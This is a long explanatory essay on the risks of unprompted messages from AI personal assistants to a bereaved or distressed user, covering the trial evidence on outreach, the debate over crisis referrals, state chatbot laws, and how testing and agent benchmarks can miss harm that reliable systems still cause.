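A much larger trial shows that a well-meant offer of help can go wrong. In *JAMA* in 2022, Gregory Simon and colleagues reported on almost 19,000 adult outpatients in four American health systems who had said in a questionnaire that they often thought about death or self-harm. One group continued with usual care. Another was also offered care management, in which staff regularly assessed their risk and helped them stay in treatment. A third was offered online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as paced breathing,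 with a coach who sent supportive messages.

Over 18 months, about 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered skills training. The difference between care management and usual care could easily have been due to chance. The estimated risk with skills training was 29% higher than with usual care (confidence interval 2% to 64%), which means about eight more people in every thousand harmed themselves.

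The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, and nobody knows why the offer might have done harm. Most people offered the training never seriously took it up, so the cause could be the programme, the offer or what people did instead. The trial is a reason not to assume that a supportive offer is harmless, though it doesn't show that a message asking how someone is would increase self-harm. An automated check-in has far less evidence behind it than this programme had when the trial began.

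An assistant therefore shouldn't send check-ins merely because it has inferred that the user is in distress. It can send them if the user asks, and the caring letters are a sensible model for the text. A message such as "No need to reply. Your medicine reminders are still running and everything else is paused" makes no demands, tells the user something useful and doesn't pretend that the assistant has been worrying. The assistant must be ready for an answer at any hour, since a user who replies "I can't do this any more" needs a crisis response within seconds, not at the next heartbeat.

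When the user starts a conversation, the assistant has much more freedom. It can acknowledge the death, ask what would help and adjust to the answer.

### The dispute over helpline referrals

Many chatbots respond to signs of a crisis with a standard message containing a helpline number. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argue that some companies design them this way mainly to limit their own liability. They give the example of a teenager who talks about their distress for the first time, gets the standard message, and may take it as a rejection and not try again. Someone who has had a bad experience with a helpline may also have nowhere else to turn once the chatbot stops engaging.

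Their alternative draws on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to recognise a crisis. These helpers ask directly about the danger, stay with the person, and look for a next step the person is willing to take. A chatbot could do something similar by helping the user find a local support group or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It should be open about its limits and recommend emergency care when the danger warrants it, even if the user objects. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, not younger children.

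Some evidence suggests that people don't use helpline numbers. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 53 adults who described turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. About a third said they had no professional or friend available at the time, and another third feared that people would judge them. The paper also cites research in which helplines reduced immediate risk for callers, but few people used them when a number appeared out of context.

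The reply to this criticism is that a helpline offers a trained person, and nothing comparable supports leaving someone in danger with a chatbot. Of the 53 respondents, 79% were satisfied with the chatbot, but the survey was open only to people who had used AI in a crisis, and it necessarily excluded anyone who had died. A standard message also gives the right number every time, whereas a model that improvises may miss the danger or invent a service. Several of the researchers behind both papers disclose that they work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and would benefit from the legal protection that Kaveladze and colleagues propose for developers who follow agreed guidelines.

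The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the critics want to keep referrals but object to using them to end the conversation. An assistant can give a crisis line number at once and keep talking. That seems the better policy whenever the user has mentioned suicide or self-harm, since the number takes only one line.

An unprompted message is different. If the assistant added a helpline number to the bereaved user's tablet reminder, it would be giving the number out of context to someone who may only be grieving, because of an alarm that is usually false. The guard should keep helplines out of routine messages and make sure they are easy to find in the app.

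### Contacting somebody else

The guard's last option is to hand the matter to trained staff at the company that runs the assistant, if there are any, or to a person the user has named. A home-built assistant has no such staff, so its users may have only the named person and the emergency services.

Choosing whom to contact during a crisis is risky. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to the chatbot because of a distressing event in a relationship. One said their boyfriend was both their only support and the person they were having problems with. An assistant that picked the most frequent contact in this respondent's phone would have written to the boyfriend.

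The user should name the contact in advance, see the exact text the assistant would send, and be able to withdraw permission at any time. The message can be brief and should leave out what the user wrote to the assistant. An example is "Sam asked me to let you know if they might need company. Please call them." Unless telling the user would create danger, the assistant should also tell them it is contacting this person, so that the call doesn't come as a shock.

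The example user may well have named their partner as the trusted contact. If so, after 23 March the assistant would send its request for help to a dead person's phone and count the delivery receipt as a success. When the assistant records a death, it should check whether that person is the trusted contact, an emergency contact or the recipient of any other message. It should also plan for the contact being asleep or away, and assume that an unanswered message has brought no help.

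Grief alone doesn't justify holding, changing or sending messages. The assistant should do so only after an explicit statement of danger or something close to it, and a person should review the case where possible.

### What the law requires

The laws passed so far deal mostly with what a chatbot does when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the companion detects one, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a notice, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues,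 that the user isn't communicating with a human. The notice at the start need not appear more than once a day. If an unprompted message starts the interaction, the notice would presumably have to come with it.

Whether Article 47 covers a general assistant depends on how the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines a companion. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering the user to encourage further engagement, asking unprompted "emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The article also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. An assistant that pays rent and sends reminders is probably not covered. Adding a weekly "How are you coping?" would supply one of the missing elements, though the exemption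 might still apply.

California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, has a broader definition. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this definition doesn't depend on unsolicited prompts. The law exempts bots used *only* for productivity and a few similar purposes, and it exempts voice assistants only if they are stand-alone speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the law to mean that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it counts as a companion. An assistant that remembers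 its user for months and writes friendly encouragement could therefore fall under the law, and a cautious developer would assume that it does.

A covered operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish the details. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

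In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). His parents have sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill. The law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties start that July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

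Of these laws, Adam's Law addresses unprompted messages most directly. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a companion chatbot that admits users under 18 must have push notifications off by default, and only a parent can switch them on. If no parent's account is linked, they stay off. This rule stops the exercise message but also a 15-year-old's medicine reminder, so it has the same flaw as a switch that stops everything. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply these defaults to everyone, and can change them only for users it actually knows are adults.

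The same default applies to memory of past conversations, with an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. A stored hold seems to fit that exception. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to feel emotion or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A message such as "I've been worried about you" would be hard to defend under either rule.

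If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line.

Other states have followed with similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve such laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. New York's and California's date from 2025. All of them require a crisis protocol, which must also cover threats against other people in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and eating disorders in Georgia and Washington. Most of the laws exempt virtual assistants, according to MultiState, but California's exemption is narrow, so a developer should read the definitions in each law.

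China's rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it would not have applied to a plain scheduling tool. When a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm, the draft would have required the provider to have a person take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final rules may differ on these points.

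Under New York's Article 47 and California's SB 243, the duty to refer a user to a crisis service begins when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The example user has only said that their partner died, so an assistant could comply fully with both laws and still send the birthday reminder on Monday morning.

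## Testing for harm that reliability does not prevent

The birthday reminder would also pass most software tests. It goes to the right person on the right day, so a tester who compared it with the January instruction would find nothing wrong.

### Reliable but harmful, unreliable but harmless

MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. One of her examples is a gun. If someone fires it in an empty desert, it is both reliable and safe. If someone fires it in a crowded mall, it is just as reliable, but people may die. If it jams in the mall, it is unreliable, but nobody is hurt.

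A whole system, like a single part, can be reliable and still unsafe. Leveson describes a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while polluting the surrounding area. The plant can meet its goal of making chemicals every day and still break the constraint that it must not poison anyone. The birthday task also has a goal, to send a reminder one week before the date, but in January nobody wrote down the constraint that the reminder must not go out if the partner has died.

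Leveson says nearly all software-related accidents come from unsafe requirements. Of the hundreds she has seen, none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Often the software acts on wrong information about the thing it controls. For example, it may issue a command to escape from a stall when the aircraft isn't in one. Similarly, the birthday reminder would be appropriate if the user's partner were still alive, as the task record implies.

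Her evidence is limited to the accidents she happened to study, and accident reports can't show how many accidents reliable software prevented. It is also easy to blame the requirements afterwards, because somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented almost any accident. But the distinction doesn't depend on how common such accidents are.

### What better delivery does to harmful messages

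Suppose 1,000 unprompted messages are waiting in a queue, and 2 of them would hurt the person who receives them. If delivery failures affect all messages equally, better delivery has this effect:

| Share of messages delivered | Harmless messages delivered | Harmful messages delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 898.2 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 997.0 | 2.0 |

The number of failed deliveries falls from 100 to 1, while the expected number of harmful deliveries rises slightly. If each harmless message gains 5 points and each harmful one loses 50, as in the earlier exercise example, the improvement still adds about 484 points. But better delivery can't reduce the harm, so the assistant also needs a way to treat the two harmful messages differently from the other 998.

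A guard can block harmful messages, but only while it works. Suppose it catches 90% of them. At 99.9% delivery, about 0.2 harmful messages get through on average. If the guard is down a fifth of the time and lets everything through then, the average rises to about 0.56, almost three times as many.

The main reply to Leveson is that unreliable components can still affect safety. Bishop (2018) makes this point in *New paper on MISRA C*, part of a discussion of Leveson's book on a system safety mailing list. Another contribution to the list, *Relationship of reliability and safety*, notes that a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that safety requires reliability. Such a counterexample doesn't settle how much reliability matters in a particular system.

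Reliability matters a great deal for a crisis guard. Leveson makes an exception for systems whose only goal is safety. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system comes close to this, since the plant is unsafe if the system often fails when needed. But even a perfectly reliable shutdown system won't protect the plant from a dangerous condition that its specification leaves out.

A safeguard can itself cause harm. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A guard that blocks a medicine reminder would also cause harm, so testers have to look for harm the guard causes as well as harm it fails to prevent.

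### TopoClaw's claim that proactive actions are safe

In *TopoClaw*, Huang, Guan and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for safeguards. They write that "proactive actions are intrinsically safe" because these actions must pass the same checks as a direct command from the user. TopoClaw is an open-source assistant from the research institute of the phone maker OPPO. It wakes periodically to look at pending tasks and system events and decide what to do.

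They define the safety of an action *a* in a context *c* as follows:

Safe(*a*, *c*) = Π₁(*a*, *c*) AND Π₂(*a*, *c*) AND … AND Πₖ(*a*, *c*)

Each Π is a policy check that returns true or false, and the action is "safe" if all *k* checks return true. One check runs on the device that will carry out the action, in case an attacker has taken over the central program. Another limits a colleague's request to what both the colleague and the assistant's owner are allowed to do. TopoClaw also blocks changes to files outside a chosen workspace and commands it recognises as dangerous.

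The birthday reminder passes all these checks. It changes no files, runs no dangerous command and goes only to the assistant's owner. Under this definition, "safe" means no policy forbids the action, so the claim is true only for dangers covered by a written policy. A developer could add a check that returns false when a hold covers the message, but Huang and colleagues describe no check on how the recipient is doing. They also report no test results.

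Applying the same checks to prompted and unprompted actions also leaves the unprompted ones less protected. A scheduled reminder lacks the evidence that a fresh request provides, so it needs an additional check. Huang and colleagues are right to put unprompted actions through the permission checks, since skipping them would be worse. But these checks establish only that an action is permitted, and a permitted message can cause harm even when it is delivered correctly.

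### A hold that did not survive the outage

An assistant with a crisis guard can still send the birthday reminder if a restart loses the hold. Suppose the developer stored the holds in a separate file instead of the task database. The program backs up the database every five minutes but the file only once a week, because holds rarely change.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Sunday 21 March, 11 pm | The weekly backup copies the file of holds, which is empty |
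| Tuesday 23 March, evening | The user mentions the partner's death, and the guard stores a hold on the birthday reminder |
| Sunday 28 March, 8 pm | The disk fails |
| Sunday 28 March, 8:30 pm | The program restores the tasks from a copy made at 7:55 pm and the holds from the copy made on 21 March |
| Monday 29 March, 9 am | The birthday reminder is due, and the worker finds no hold |
| Monday 29 March, 9:01 am | The user reads "One week until your partner's birthday! Shall I look for a restaurant?" |

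The message arrives exactly once, as specified. No component broke its specification:

| Component | What its specification required | Did it comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task backup | Lose at most five minutes of changes | Yes |
| Backup of holds | Make a copy every Sunday at 11 pm | Yes |
| Scheduler | Start each task when it is due | Yes |
| Run-time check | Stop a task that has expired, that the user has cancelled or that a stored hold covers | Yes, because there was no stored hold |
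| Crisis guard | Look for signs of distress in the last three days of messages | Yes, because the user had written nothing since Tuesday |
| Message delivery | Deliver each message exactly once | Yes |

The missing requirement is that after a restore, the assistant must not send optional messages until the holds are at least as recent as the tasks. Keeping both in one database, as recommended earlier, meets it if the program always restores them together. If they have to be separate, code can keep a counter in both places and increase it whenever a hold changes. After this outage, the counter would be 1 in the task database and 0 in the file of holds. The worker would then withhold optional messages, send the medicine reminder as a fixed text, and try to rebuild the hold from the chat of 23 March.

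Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can result from components that work as designed but interact in unsafe ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which an AI assistant for maintenance work retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no individual part appears to have failed.

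The assistant as a whole was arguably unreliable, because the hold existed to stop this message and didn't. Pan and colleagues would probably agree. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, and that the definition should cover unacceptable behaviour as well as wrong results. If the definition is broad enough, every harmful message counts as a failure, and much of the disagreement with Leveson is about words. But someone still has to think of each requirement before an accident, and testing each component against its own specification won't reveal that a requirement is missing.

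### A test that combines faults with changes in the user's life

Leveson recommends identifying the hazards of the whole system first and then tracing them to its parts. For the example user, the hazards include a reminder about a dead partner's birthday, a second tablet, a missed dose after reminders silently stopped, and a double rent payment. For each one, testers can ask how it could happen even if every component did its job. That question leads to conditions that belong in the test:

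| What varies | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Rent, medicine, exercise, birthday |
| Fault | None; a crash before sending; a crash after sending but before storing the result; a three-day delay; a restore from mismatched backups; a request delivered twice; a guard that doesn't respond |
| Change in the user's life | None; the task is no longer needed; the user has mentioned a death; the user has mentioned suicidal thoughts; the user has written something harmless that resembles distress |

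There are 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 combinations, and running them all is practical because the bank, the phone and the clock can be simulated. Testers often save time by covering every pair of values at least once, which here takes only 35 runs. But those runs could easily miss the one combination in which the lost hold causes harm, where the birthday task, the mismatched backups and the death occur together.

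The test itself has six steps:

1. Before running anything, people write down which payments and messages should occur in each combination, which should not, and where either result is acceptable. Bereaved people and clinicians should help with the cases that involve distress.
2. The tester sets up the four tasks and introduces the change in the user's life, sometimes before the fault and sometimes during the outage.
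3. The tester causes the fault, restarts the assistant, and lets the simulated clock run for at least two weeks, so that late requests arrive and holds reach their review dates.
4. The simulated bank and phone keep their own records of every payment and message, as the services in LIMBO do. The tester compares these records with the expected results and ignores the assistant's own report.
5. People who don't know which combination they are looking at read the text of each message, because a permitted reminder may still contain a cheerful greeting.
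6. The tester deliberately deletes a hold and repeats the test. If it still reports no problem, the test itself is faulty.

The results should count wrongful silence as well as wrongful contact. An assistant that never sends anything would get a perfect score for avoiding hurtful messages. After the partner's death, the two kinds of error look like this:

| Task | Wrongful contact | Wrongful silence |
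| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | A cheerful greeting, or a late reminder that could lead to a second tablet | No reminder, and no notice that reminders have stopped |
| Rent | A request for the landlord to refund a payment that never happened twice | No notice that the bank refused the payment |
| Exercise | Any encouragement while the hold is in place | No messages after the user has asked for them again |
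| Birthday | Any reminder before the user decides what to do with the task | No reminder after the user has chosen to mark the day |

Testers should keep the two counts separate and rate the severity of each error. If they combined everything into one score, hundreds of correct decisions about exercise could hide one dangerous decision about medicine.

This procedure still covers only conditions that somebody thought of. Leveson makes the same criticism of simulation in general, and points out that accidents happen when the developers' assumptions are false. Testers can reduce the problem by adding a condition to the table after every complaint and near miss, but they can't eliminate it.

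### How little a clean run proves

Suppose 300 independent trials produce no harmful message. If the true chance of harm in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. A result of 1% means that the trials can't rule out a risk that high, not that the risk is 1%. An assistant that sends three unprompted messages a day sends about 1,100 a year, so a 1% risk per message would mean about 11 harmful messages a year for each user.

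Such a test can easily miss the problem in the queue with 2 harmful messages in every 1,000. If a tester draws 300 messages at random from a very large queue with that rate, there is about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) that none of them will be harmful. It would take about 1,500 trials with no harmful messages to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

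The bound also requires independent trials. If a tester runs each of the 140 combinations ten times and sees no failure, the upper bound on the risk for any one combination is 26%, because it has only ten runs. Pooling all 1,400 runs seems to put the risk below about 0.2%, but that figure is an average over the test's mix of conditions, which will differ from the mix in users' lives.

Repeating a test is useful where a language model makes the decision, because its output varies. It is much less useful for the lost hold, where code does the same thing each time. One run with the right restore would reveal that problem, which three hundred runs without a restore would miss. Once a test covers the main faults, adding a new kind of fault may therefore find more problems than adding repetitions.

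Leveson has a more basic objection to numbers like these. She writes that in virtually every accident she examined, the system's risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. She criticizes assessments that combine the failure rates of individual components and assume the failures are independent. Trials of the whole assistant avoid part of this problem because they can expose harmful interactions between parts that each work correctly. But the bound covers only the conditions tested, so she would be right to object if a company presented it as the risk to real users.

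Test results also become outdated. Pan and colleagues say that developers need to retest the affected parts whenever they change a prompt, model, tool or workflow, because the old evidence may no longer apply. This is a lot of work when an assistant changes every few weeks. Developers can reduce it by automating the tests of the 140 combinations and running them before each release, with people reading only the messages that differ from last time.

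### What current tests measure

*Proactive Agent Research Environment*, or PARE (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing a personal assistant that acts without being asked. It simulates a phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The user has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would, while the assistant can reach every app directly. The assistant watches the user's actions and incoming notifications, and either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries it out.

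Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best of the seven models tested, each succeeding in about 42% of runs across 143 tasks. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of tasks, but in all four on only 18.2%. When Nathani and colleagues made tool calls fail at random, Claude's success rate stayed between 40% and 45%, even when 40% of calls failed. Newer models may well score higher.

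These figures don't measure how often an assistant would hurt somebody. The faults PARE simulates are failed tool calls and irrelevant notifications, not a crash that erases part of the assistant's memory. The simulated user also has to approve each task before the assistant acts, and PARE treats a rejected proposal as only a minor nuisance. But a proposal to plan a dead partner's birthday hurts the user as soon as they read it, even if they reject it. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not reflect people's emotional state and that the tasks may not cover work that lasts several days. They suggest adding a banking app, where mistakes would be more serious.

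*π-Bench* (2026) does cover long periods. It gives five simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee, 20 work sessions each. Most sessions begin with a vague request, but a heartbeat or another outside signal can also start one. Each task includes needs that the user doesn't mention at first. The *proactivity* score is the share of these needs that the agent meets or asks about before the user has to explain them. The *completeness* score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

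GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score of nine models, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, at 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, because it often waited for the user to supply missing details. Removing earlier related sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points on average and completeness by only 2.5, so the agents did use what they had learned in those sessions.

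For the bereaved user, however, this test largely rewards the wrong skill. An agent earns credit for carrying forward an old preference, such as a way of naming files, but the birthday task requires it to notice that an old fact is no longer true. An agent earns no credit on either score for leaving the user alone, because every task contains needs for it to discover.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from average success, using twelve metrics grouped into consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability, and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Most models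 performed well when tools had a 20% chance of failing, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded.

An agent can score high on one of their consistency metrics and still be unsafe. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1. If the task is to send the birthday reminder, an assistant that sends it in all five runs gets a perfect score, whatever has happened to the partner. An assistant that sensibly held it back once would score 0.36.

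Rabanser and colleagues warn that high reliability doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, and they leave safety out of the overall score so that good averages can't hide rare disasters. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity of 1, still scores 0.99. The customer-service rules cover harms such as wrong refunds and unauthorised changes. A rule against contacting a user about a dead partner would fit into the same formula, but somebody would have to add it, and a language model would have to judge whether the agent had broken it.

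| Condition | PARE | *π-Bench* | Rabanser and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant acts without a request | Yes | In some sessions | No |
| Tools fail | Yes | Not a test condition | Yes |
| The assistant restarts with some of its records missing | No | No | No |
| The user is in distress | No | No | No |
| Silence is the right answer | Only until a useful task appears | No | No |

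LIMBO adds requests that stay pending, and PersonaMem-v3 adds sensitive events that an assistant should not mention, but neither has both. PARE would be a good starting point for a combined test because it already has timed events, tool failures and a user who can say no. It would still need a clock that runs for weeks, a restart that restores old records, and tasks that the assistant passes only if the user's phone stays silent.
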